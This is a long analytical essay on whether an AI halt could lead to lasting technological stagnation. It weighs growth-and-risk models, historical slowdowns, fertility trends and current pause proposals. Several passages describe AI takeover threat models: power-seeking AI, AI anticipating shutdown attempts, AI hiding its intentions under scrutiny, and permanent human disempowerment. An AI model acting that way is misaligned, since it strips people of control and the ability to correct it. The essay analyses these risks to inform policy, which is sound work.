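In the model, danger first rises with technology and then falls as people become rich enough to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their example, they set the present danger at 0.1% a year, growth at 2% and γ at 1.5. The danger then rises for about 25 more years before it begins to fall, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would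 raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the same numbers, stopping all technological progress for 50 years would lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 62%. A 200-year stop would lower it to about 53%. Permanently slower growth would lower it much more, because humanity would spend longer at every level of technology. At 1% growth instead of 2%, the chance of survival is at most about 42%. At 0.1%, it is at most about one in 5,000.

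Fading growth is worse still. With these numbers, humanity can survive indefinitely only if income eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Under the idea production function, a constant number of human researchers would make income grow only with the square root of time if β is 3, and with time to the power of 1.5 if β is 1. Both rates are far too slow, so if the model is right, human research could prevent a plateau in income, but extinction would eventually be certain.

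### What the result depends on

These conclusions apply to an endless future, in which even a tiny constant danger must eventually cause a catastrophe. But a halt of 50 or 200 years adds a limited amount of risk, and people can still reach a safer world if they then resume progress.

The result also depends on γ being above 1. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that growth makes safety more valuable relative to consumption only if people value extra consumption less as they get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, that value has to fall fast enough to put γ above 1. Otherwise, the danger never falls fast enough for humanity to survive indefinitely, even with the best policy. Most economic estimates put γ between 1 and 2, but they are based on ordinary choices about work and saving, and nobody has measured how much people would pay to prevent extinction.

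Transition risk, the chance of disaster that comes with each new technology, weakens the case for speed. If that chance is the same however quickly the next technology follows, faster growth brings the dangers forward without changing the total risk, while stopping for good avoids the dangers of technologies not yet developed. If developing many technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster growth raises the total risk unless people respond by spending more on safety.

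AI would likely make new dangers harder to handle by speeding up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a future in which AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, and warns that people would face much the same dangers as they would have over the century, with far less time to respond. Some protections work equally well however fast progress is. A city that monitors its sewage for new viruses can watch for those from ten laboratories as easily as from one. But agreeing on new laws or treaties is harder to speed up.

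In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that transition risk may limit the safest growth rate, but they add that this rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". 2PM, a business newsletter, quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) and concludes that pausing only prolongs humanity's exposure to danger. That conclusion goes too far, because the safest growth rate could be positive but lower than today's, and the passage is about technology as a whole, not AI.

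The difference matters because an AI halt slows one technology and leaves the rest alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the tools and policies that protect people improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can then eliminate any chance of survival. They say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technology. In their model, a ban on a dangerous activity counts as spending on safety, because people give up some income to lower the danger. A halt to AI could be such a ban, but it could also be a step towards stagnation if only AI could keep growth going. The model alone isn't enough to determine which description fits better.

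Governments may not spend as sensibly on safety as the model assumes. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft, argues that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest and will keep doing so however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) predicts that people will invest more in safety as the danger grows, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents them.

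Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes even by conventional standards. If rivalry is the cause, the failure could easily last. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, finds some of the objections strong and advises readers not to change their views much because of the paper. The later versions answer some of the criticism, but that advice still seems sound for decisions about AI in particular.

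### Whether stagnation would freeze the danger too

Much of the danger that people expect this century comes from technology that does not exist yet. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates about a 19% chance that humanity will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. To estimate the risk if growth stopped now, one commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft removes misaligned AI and unforeseen dangers from that total and reduces the share from engineered pandemics, which leaves between 0.3% and 4% a century.

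According to one reply, Ord's figure does not measure present danger because it covers a century of further progress. The reply's guess is that if the present danger is 1% a century, most of it comes from nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so ending growth would lower it only to about 0.8%.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because both put the danger in a stagnant world far below the 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their illustration. The pair chose that figure to match one the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The next table shows how much depends on this assumption.

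| Danger in a stagnant world | Over 50 years | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 4% a century | 2% | 8% | 34% |
| 1% a century | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Natural causes only (upper estimate) | 0.006% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The last row uses an estimate, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. The estimate is based on the long record of such disasters and how long other mammal species have survived. Even over a plateau of 100,000 years, the chance of extinction from these disasters would be at most about 11%. Natural disasters are therefore almost no reason to hurry, and the argument that stagnation is dangerous has to rest on threats that people create.

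At 1% a century, a 200-year halt would add at most two percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe. That is a terrible risk by ordinary standards, but anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity would accept it if the halt removed even a quarter of that danger. At 0.1% a year, the same halt would not be worth the risk unless it made AI much safer or AI would have done little to reduce the other dangers. The length of the stagnation matters just as much, because the risk in each row grows over time.

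The danger would probably not stay constant, however. The world has dismantled most of the nuclear warheads it had in the 1980s, which took diplomacy but no new invention. If people in a stagnant world could reduce a danger of 0.1% a year by 1% of its current level each year, the total risk over all future time would be about 10%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's proof that stagnation ends in catastrophe does not apply to such a world, because the proof assumes that the danger stays the same as long as technology does.

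But the danger could also rise while technology stagnates. Methods for engineering viruses become cheaper and more widely known even if nobody improves them, so more people could eventually use them. Human researchers would also keep making progress in biology during an AI halt, though more and more slowly. The world would therefore face new biological dangers as well as old ones, possibly without advanced AI to help develop vaccines, but it would have more time to prepare for each danger.

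A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* compares the danger ahead to a mountain, and suggests that if humanity is now near the foot and the peak is very high, it might do better to stay where it is. This is a reasonable argument for never building superintelligence, or for waiting until there is a safer route, but not for a delay that leaves the danger ahead just as great.

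### Whether a safe period will ever come

The case for moving quickly through a dangerous period assumes that a safe one follows. Some writers on existential risk call the present the "time of perils" because they expect danger to be high for a while and then fall permanently to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that they have given little reason to expect this. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, goes through Thorstad's objections to three arguments for the time of perils view.

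One argument that the danger will fall is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that nobody has made this argument precise enough to show that the danger would fall below 1% a century. Another argument is that people will settle other planets, which would protect them from some disasters but probably not from misaligned AI or bioterrorism.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three, but objects to the version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that version, danger depends on how much people produce and consume, but in practice it plausibly comes from the technology itself, such as better methods of making biological agents. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the original assumption on the grounds that a design harms nobody until someone builds it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made danger depend directly on technology,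 and think their new model withstands the criticism.

Thorstad also doubts that spending more on safety will always work. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and people would probably use the technology for mining and war as well as defence. This objection also applies to the new model, which assumes that enough spending can reduce any danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if no safe period is coming, catastrophe is certain anyway, so faster growth can't make it more likely. But they acknowledge that faster growth can make it happen sooner. If progress leads to a world with a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity would get through only four more centuries on average, compared with 99 on a plateau with a 1% risk. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's doubts therefore has a reason to prefer a plateau, as long as the risk there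 really is low.

In a comment on Harris's summary, Wei Dai asks what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever. A civilization at technological maturity could build defences against every known danger, and no new technology would create unexpected ones. Dai puts the chance that some danger has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning is plausible, and it suggests that maturity would be much safer than a plateau, where people would still lack many of the defences that further progress would have made possible.

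Harris's summary also drew the objection that Thorstad leaves out AI, which many people consider the main reason to expect a safe period. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils but does not assess the idea. This case matters most for a halt, because if AI that shares human goals could permanently hold down every other danger, each year without it would expose humanity to avoidable risk. But people would first have to build it without disaster, and it would have to be extremely effective. Cutting the risk from 20% a century to 10% would raise the time humanity could expect to survive only from four centuries to nine.

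### The post-growth reply

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons: growth uses more energy and materials, extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries is fading anyway. They also think the pursuit of growth makes AI more dangerous, because companies compete for profit and speed at the expense of safety. On this view, people could live well in a steady economy and decide more safely what to do about AI.

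A steady economy need not be technologically stagnant. O'Neill and colleagues want society to choose its technologies selectively, and some of those, such as better vaccines or cleaner energy, could make people safer without raising GDP much. This answers part of the worry about a halt. But people who had enough of everything could still keep nuclear weapons if they feared their neighbours. And if research runs down for lack of people or ideas, society will have fewer new technologies to choose from.

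Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives some support to the post-growth view. A government in the model that cares more about the future spends more on safety even if its people are no richer, and halving the rate at which it discounts the future has roughly the same effect as doubling income. A stagnant civilization could therefore make itself much safer by changing its priorities, though in this model it could not remove the danger completely. If it brought the risk down to 0.1% a century, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

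## How long stagnation would last, and whether it is easier to recover from than AI failure

Every extra century of stagnation adds to the gains people miss and to the chance that some disaster strikes. But if growth eventually resumes, humanity can still reach technological maturity, and the stagnation would not have been an existential catastrophe. An AI disaster that kills everyone would make recovery impossible. Stagnation therefore looks easier to recover from, though this depends on how soon it would end and which kind of AI failure it is compared with.

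### How long MacAskill and Lifland expect it to last

MacAskill thinks stagnation could last for centuries or even millennia. He concedes that it would end if just one country restarted technological progress, and that one probably would if the world contained many societies whose cultures and institutions kept changing. He adds in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that without artificial general intelligence nobody could lock in a set of values forever, so a culture that restarts growth should eventually emerge, but he worries that this might take thousands of years.

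Part of the worry is that much of the world already shares a global culture, and societies are becoming more alike. If that culture turned against science, there might be no other society left to continue scientific work. A world government could make this more likely. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes MacAskill's comparison of early Chinese philosophy to molten glass. The philosophy could still take almost any shape more than 2,000 years ago, when many schools of thought competed, but by the Song dynasty (960–1279) it had set. MacAskill suspects that something similar could happen to the whole world. However, his comparison concerns moral ideas, and a settled philosophy does not have to stop invention. Song China was one of the most inventive societies in history.

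MacAskill also expects population decline to make a restart harder. In a world of 100 million people, a single unusual country would have very few researchers. It could try to raise its birth rate first, but the extra people would make it richer only after hundreds of years, so it would need a motive other than money. Global catastrophes might also set civilization back whenever it began to recover.

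Lifland finds most of this unconvincing. He gives less than a 5% chance that the world becomes culturally uniform and stays that way for millennia, partly because a stagnant world would lack the technology to enforce uniformity. He doesn't see population decline as a separate reason to expect long stagnation, because it could continue for that long only in a uniform world. Otherwise, the cultures with the largest families would take over. Countries would also have a strong incentive to break the taboos on human cloning or genetic enhancement, since any that did might become a world power.

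Lifland considers repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. An example in the notes to What We Owe The Future shows why a second collapse might be more likely than the first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilization is robust, with a 1% risk of collapse in the century after it reaches today's technology, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 40% risk. The overall risk is about 5%. A collapse would be evidence that civilization was fragile, which would raise the estimated risk of a second collapse after rebuilding to about 33%. A stagnant civilization would face that risk every century, not just for one. If the risk were 40% a century, the chance of another collapse within 500 years would be about 92%.

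However, such a cycle could continue for millennia only if something destroyed civilization every time it reached a certain level, whatever the circumstances, yet never killed everyone. Bostrom points out that such a cause would have to be very special. Lifland adds that the best protection against repeated collapse is to prevent catastrophes and build refuges for survivors, neither of which depends much on how fast technology progresses.

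### Why the average length misleads

MacAskill uses a simple example to argue that the expected length of stagnation is over 1,000 years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000 years. If a couple of centuries means 200 years, the average is

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

Lifland expects about 600 years and puts the chance of 10,000 years or more below 2%.

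In MacAskill's example, stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the danger of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% over 200 years, and catastrophe is almost certain over 10,000 years. The overall chance is therefore 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 26%. Using the average duration of 1,180 years would wrongly give 69%, because stagnation never lasts 1,180 years in this example.

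The two answers differ so much because a risk cannot exceed 100%. In the long case, catastrophe is already 99% likely after 5,000 years. The next 5,000 years raise the average length by 500 years but add almost nothing to the risk.

| Length of stagnation | Catastrophe at 0.1% a year | Catastrophe at 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years (90% likely) | 18% | 2% |
| 10,000 years (10% likely) | almost 100% | 63% |
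| Both cases, weighted by their chances | 26% | 8% |
| Mistaken figure based on 1,180 years | 69% | 11% |

Stagnation can be shorter on average and still be more dangerous. Suppose, in line with Lifland's figures, that it has a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years and an average length of 600. The other cases must then average about 400 years. If they all lasted that long, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year would give a total risk of about 35%, higher than in MacAskill's example. A 1% risk each century would give about 5%, lower than in his example. The typical length of stagnation matters most when the world is very dangerous, but a small chance of an extremely long stagnation matters more when the world is fairly safe. At 1% a century, that small chance accounts for about a quarter of the risk with Lifland's figures and more than three quarters in MacAskill's example.

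This also affects Lifland's conclusion that MacAskill overrates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold. Lifland thinks stagnation is about one seventh as likely as MacAskill does and would last about two thirds as long, and he multiplies the two differences. Assuming that the risk falls in proportion to the average length of stagnation is reasonable only if the danger in each century is small.

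None of these lengths is based on data. They also apply to stagnation in a world where nobody has yet worked out how to build advanced AI. If governments halted AI now, people would already know a great deal about how to build it, so growth might pick up soon after the halt ended, as long as the necessary skills and factories remained.

### How past slowdowns ended

Several societies have stopped advancing for centuries. In ancient Greece, incomes probably rose for a few hundred years before about 300 BC. The historian Ian Morris believes they rose substantially, though MacAskill considers Morris's estimates much too high. Nobody knows exactly why growth faded. War and conquest by Macedon and Rome are plausible causes, although Ptolemy and Galen, who both wrote in Greek, did their great scientific work under Roman rule. Sustained growth came to Greece about 2,000 years later, with industrial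 technology from western Europe.

Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in the Islamic world held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in western Europe held fewer than a thousand. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 books and European presses printed a billion. Scholars disagree about when Islamic science slowed down, but according to What We Owe The Future, a marked slowdown had clearly begun between 1200 and 1400. Explanations include the growing power of religious authorities and the Mongol conquests. Modern industry and science arrived from Europe in the nineteenth century, roughly 400 to 700 years after the slowdown began.

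Song China had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and a large iron industry. Its lead faded over the following centuries, and historians have blamed the Mongol conquest, later restrictions on foreign trade, and cheap labour that left little reason to build machines. Industrial technology came from abroad in the nineteenth century, and fast growth began only in the late twentieth.

Tasmania's decline lasted longest. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people slowly lost their more complex tools. Their last bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Some groups had once relied heavily on fish, but in 1777 Tasmanians reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's men offered them fresh fish. They probably lost these skills because a few thousand isolated people had too few experts to learn from, so a skill could be lost when the last person who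 had mastered it died. British colonisation ended the isolation and killed most of the population.

In all four cases, the technology that ended the slowdown came from other societies, and a worldwide plateau would have no outsiders to learn from. The Industrial Revolution is better evidence for Lifland's view, because growth that started in one region eventually spread to most of the world. But that growth started only after about 10,000 years of farming. The peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industrial technology, and MacAskill notes that nobody knows when, or whether, they would have industrialised on their own.

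People on a future plateau would start from a far better position than past stagnant societies did. They would have modern science, schools and machines, and they would know from their ancestors' example that fast growth is possible. The causes of stagnation would also differ. Conquest, isolation and hostile authorities held back past societies, while economists now worry about a shortage of researchers and easy discoveries. History is therefore a poor guide to how long a modern plateau would last. It does show that societies can stagnate for many centuries without collapsing, and that small, isolated ones are the most likely to forget what they know.

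### The danger of acting too late

A government that waits too long might be unable to escape stagnation, even if it is determined to. Jones reached this conclusion by adding family decisions to the model behind the Empty Planet result. In this version, parents ignore the possibility that their children will have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best. A government could correct this, for instance with generous support for families. Jones compared where the best policy would lead if a government adopted it early with where it would lead after a long decline.

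The answer depends on how much knowledge people have relative to their numbers, which Jones measures as

x = A^β / N^λ

With suitable units, productivity grows at a rate of 1/x, so growth is 1% a year when x is 100. Each year x changes by

β − λ × n × x

where n is the growth rate of the population. When the population shrinks, n is negative, so x keeps rising and productivity growth keeps falling.

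Jones sets β at 2 and λ at 0.75 and lets the population fall by 0.5% a year until the government acts. If it acts while productivity is still growing by more than about 0.1% a year, the population eventually grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%, with no ceiling. If it waits longer, the policy that is best for families leads to an empty planet anyway. The population grows for a while, but too slowly to stop x from rising. Then it starts to shrink, after which income rises by only another 31% before levelling off.

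The outcome changes because children take time to raise. People in the growing society spend 46% of their time on having and educating children, compared with an eighth at first. The extra children's ideas are worth that time while research is going well, but once progress has nearly stopped, another person adds too little to knowledge to justify it. If productivity growth starts at 1% a year, Jones's formulas imply that a government has about 240 years to act.

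After 240 years, people in the trap could still choose to have large families. The population would have fallen by about 70%, but starting from today's level, that leaves roughly as many people as in 1950. In the model they don't choose large families, because by its measure of welfare the burden on them outweighs the benefit. That measure discounts future benefits by 1.1% a year, the rate at which people in the model die. A government that gave more weight to distant generations would probably still find the effort worthwhile long after this deadline.

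The deadline also depends on how much ideas contribute to income. If they contribute more than Jones assumes, a government can wait longer. If they contribute much less, even acting today would not prevent an empty planet. Jones's model does not include AI. If people could resume AI development, software might do the research even if births did not recover.

### Whether large families would restore the population

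The population might recover without any policy if some groups kept having many children. If children of large families tend to want large families too, because of their genes or upbringing, their descendants will make up more and more of the population until it starts to grow again.

The growth of the Amish, a religious community in North America, shows how quickly a small group could repopulate the world. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that they numbered about 5,000 in 1920 and about 280,000 in 2013. They have more than six children per family, which more than makes up for the many who leave. Their population grew by about 4.4% a year. At even half that rate, there would be ten billion Amish in less than 500 years, though nobody expects this to happen.

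Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, explain why a recovery is not guaranteed. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, and p the share of those daughters who go on to have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

If women in the group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay, p × F is 0.96. Each generation of the group is then 4% smaller than the last, even though its women have more than enough children to replace themselves. Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which the population declines even though some people join the group. In that example, women outside the group have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters choose large families.

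With these numbers, though, the group shrinks by only about 1.3% per generation and takes about 1,500 years to halve. If 82% of the daughters stayed instead of 80%, it would grow. So the example proves that recovery is not automatic, but it also shows that a slightly higher share of daughters staying would be enough. With three daughters per woman, about what the Amish have, a group grows as long as more than a third of them stay.

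The stronger evidence against a recovery is that birth rates are falling among high-fertility groups as well. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 countries, mostly poorer ones, which account for 60% of the world's births. In 46 of them, women born later had fewer children by age 30. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and found the same decline in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

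Some researchers have used models of inherited fertility to argue that a lasting decline is unlikely. Arenberg and colleagues object that one of these models, by Collins and Page (2019), implies that fertility should already be rising in rich countries, where it has instead fallen for half a century. They also cite Vogl (2020), who found that inherited differences in family size have had only a small effect on overall fertility so far.

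Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, also think births will probably stay low for a long time. They point out that government support for parents can have a large effect on births in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes, for instance because some couples have their children sooner.

This evidence covers two or three generations, while a stagnation of 10,000 years would last more than 300 generations. The decline could continue that long only if every high-fertility group either stopped having large families or saw too many of its children leave. That seems very unlikely, so these groups are a good reason to doubt the longest estimates. They are a much weaker reason to expect growth to resume within 200 years, because a group that starts with fewer than a million people needs centuries to change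 the world's population.

The timing of a recovery matters even if recovery is certain. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) compares futures in which fertility stays low with futures in which it rebounds. If fertility only returns to replacement, the population stays at whatever size it has reached by then, so a century of delay at a decline of 1% a year permanently leaves the world with about 63% fewer people. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) adds that a very small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

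More people also means more growth only if some of them do research. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that the world's population will fall and that innovation will pause for several centuries, starting in about forty years. He expects the population to grow again through insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, who lose little by resisting new technology when there is hardly any. But Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, and a world full of similar communities might have few scientists. These groups might become more open to new technology once they were the majority, or people who left them might do the inventing. Either way, innovation would probably recover later than births.

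### How much people could undo after an AI failure

If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to recover. Bostrom mentions that another intelligent species could evolve in the billion or so years before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. But he considers this far from certain, especially if the great apes also died out, and a new species might not care about anything that people value.

Humans might also survive but lose control of their future to AI. Early on, they could perhaps still shut the systems down. They would have much less chance against AI that planned better than they did, ran in data centres all over the world and expected a shutdown attempt. Lifland, using a framework by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, considers a case in which AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He puts the chance that this would end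 in the permanent disempowerment of humanity at 80%, and the chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, which implies a 76% chance of existential catastrophe by this route in that case.

In MacAskill's example of stagnation, the chance of catastrophe was 8% at the lower level of danger and 26% at the higher one. By these numbers, an AI failure on that scale would be roughly three to nine times as likely as stagnation to become irreversible. This comparison leaves out how likely each is to begin. The figures are personal guesses, and Lifland is more pessimistic about AI than Carlsmith is.

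A small group of people might use AI to rule the world for a very long time. Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. AI police and soldiers might never change sides, and a worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies. A ruler could also train AI to enforce the same policies after his death. But human rulers or their heirs might change their minds or quarrel, so such a regime seems easier to recover from than rule by AI with goals of its own.

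In a more limited disaster, AI might help someone cause a pandemic or bring down power grids without ending civilization. Societies have recovered quickly from terrible losses before, though the deaths are permanent. Hiroshima had an estimated 255,000 to 343,000 inhabitants before the atomic bomb destroyed much of it in 1945, and 357,000 ten years later. Since 1960, annual world output has fallen only a few times, and according to one set of World Bank figures, it passed its previous peak within two years each time.

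A limited disaster might make a worse one less likely. Lifland has some hope that a "huge warning shot" would alert people to the danger. But he largely agrees with the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Lifland's 80% estimate implies that about one in five failures on that scale would stop short of permanent disempowerment.

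### Whether AI could carry civilization on

A minority view is that an AI takeover would not necessarily end anything important. MacAskill points out that if AI replaced humanity, AI agents would continue civilization, and he calls it an open question how good or bad that civilization would be. On this view, the danger of AI is that the civilization that survives may be a worse one, while a deadly pandemic or an asteroid could leave none at all.

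Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, and he does not think it matters whether our descendants belong to the same species. On this definition, an AI takeover is not extinction if AI systems count as our descendants. They would probably reach technological maturity, which a stagnant human civilization might never do. Someone who expected AI systems to have rich and happy lives could therefore prefer even an unplanned takeover to permanent stagnation.

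Lifland thinks it at least 95% likely that a civilization run by misaligned AI would be bad. He argues that most goals an AI could have would lead to a world with almost nothing that humans value. It is also unclear whether AI systems would be conscious. If they weren't, they could fill the galaxy with machinery and nobody would be there to enjoy it.

The minority view might be right about some takeovers, but it is hardly a reason to take the risk. People would have to get the character of their successors right the first time, because they could not correct a mistake later. Even if the future went well for AI, the people it had killed or pushed aside would gain little from it.

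### Speed, warning and second chances

Stagnation and AI failure also differ in how much time people would have to respond. Nobody knows how fast an AI disaster would unfold, so most of the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Outcome | How fast it could happen | Likely warning | Chances to correct course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Decades to centuries | Falling growth and birth rates | Many, in every country and generation |
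| Extinction caused by AI | Perhaps days to years | Unclear, possibly none | Only beforehand |
| Permanent loss of control | Perhaps months to decades | Signs that are easy to misread | Mostly beforehand |
| Lasting rule by a few | Months to years | Power visibly concentrating | Some, while others still have power |
| Limited AI disaster | Hours to months | Varies | Many afterwards |

Statistics on births and productivity would show stagnation coming long before it did serious harm. One country could try family benefits, another could reform its universities, and a third could allow genetic enhancement. If all of them failed, the next generation could try something else. A country that found a way to grow even 1% a year faster than its neighbours would be about 2.7 times as rich as them after a century if they started equally rich, so others would have a strong reason to copy it.

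The slow pace of stagnation also has a disadvantage. No single year is an emergency, so politicians can keep leaving the problem to their successors. Some remedies, such as higher birth rates, take a long time to work. A society could therefore have plenty of warning and still act too late to recover easily.

With AI, the warnings may come too close to the disaster, or people may explain them away. Soares expects companies to convince themselves that their systems are safe, because they are under pressure to release them. Lifland adds that whatever makes one system misaligned would probably affect others. Many of them could already be in use by the time one did something alarming. People might get a second chance if the first failure were small, but they cannot count on that.

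People in a stagnant world could still decide to build AI later, using whatever they had learned about safety in the meantime. They would need enough engineers and chip factories, and a government willing to allow it.

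## Whether a temporary halt could become permanent

A government that halts AI can promise to let development resume, but it cannot bind later governments. Their decisions matter because only a halt lasting generations could cause stagnation. In Jones's model, income takes roughly 50 to 250 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most current proposals are for much shorter delays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety. In November he proposed a law under which a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

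Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, and will postpone it again if its safety work falls short, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, he calculates, six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days, and six waits of 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half. The longer delay is roughly what Amodei wanted in September, but it is far too short to affect population or the supply of ideas. Companies could also keep training and selling models during the waiting period, so it isn't a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)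 calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask for a halt, so it has no length or exit condition. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the letter, which 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed by then, and includes comments from some of them. One OpenAI researcher writes that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory promises to fight any attempt to pause forever and fears "endless unachievable gates to proceed".

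In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites several incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and no court had ruled by the day after they filed. A permanent injunction in California needs no end date, but a court can change or lift it if the facts or the law change. The injunction would bind only the companies in the case, so developers in China could continue their work.

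Politicians have begun to call for pauses too. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres. Without new data centres, people would also get less out of the AI they already have.

Only Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt that could clearly last for generations, under a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with the help of genetically enhanced researchers, though he presumes this would come after a very long delay.

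| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60–90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | The most advanced models at five companies | Up to the court | A further ruling or a change in the law |
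| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Superhuman AI everywhere | No limit | A decision by governments |

Even a fifty-year halt would end before the population had shrunk much. Suppose the halt begins now and the population starts to fall by 1% a year in 2056, the earlier of the two forecasts. Fifty years into the halt, there would be 18% fewer people than at the peak, and after 200 years there would be 82% fewer. The treaty is therefore the only one of these proposals that could cause stagnation if it worked as its supporters intend. The others could do so only if governments extended them far beyond their original purpose.

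### How a short halt could become a long one

Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes three routes to an indefinite halt. Governments could pass an indefinite ban, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a halt meant to be temporary. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone could build it. Barnett compares this last route to American nuclear power, which is legal but has barely grown since 1990.

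Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary halt by default. If developers must first prove that their systems are safe, he doubts they could do so even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. People who fear for their jobs would also lobby to keep the halt. The longer it lasted, the more alarming it would be to lift, because chips and algorithms might improve in the meantime and developers could then suddenly build far more powerful systems.

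These are good reasons to expect some delay, but Barnett's estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause would include an open-ended halt that lasted only eleven years. The chance of a halt lasting a century must be lower, probably much lower.

Bostrom also warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give much more weight to what happens now than to what happens soon, while barely distinguishing between two dates in the far future. Bostrom's example is someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water.

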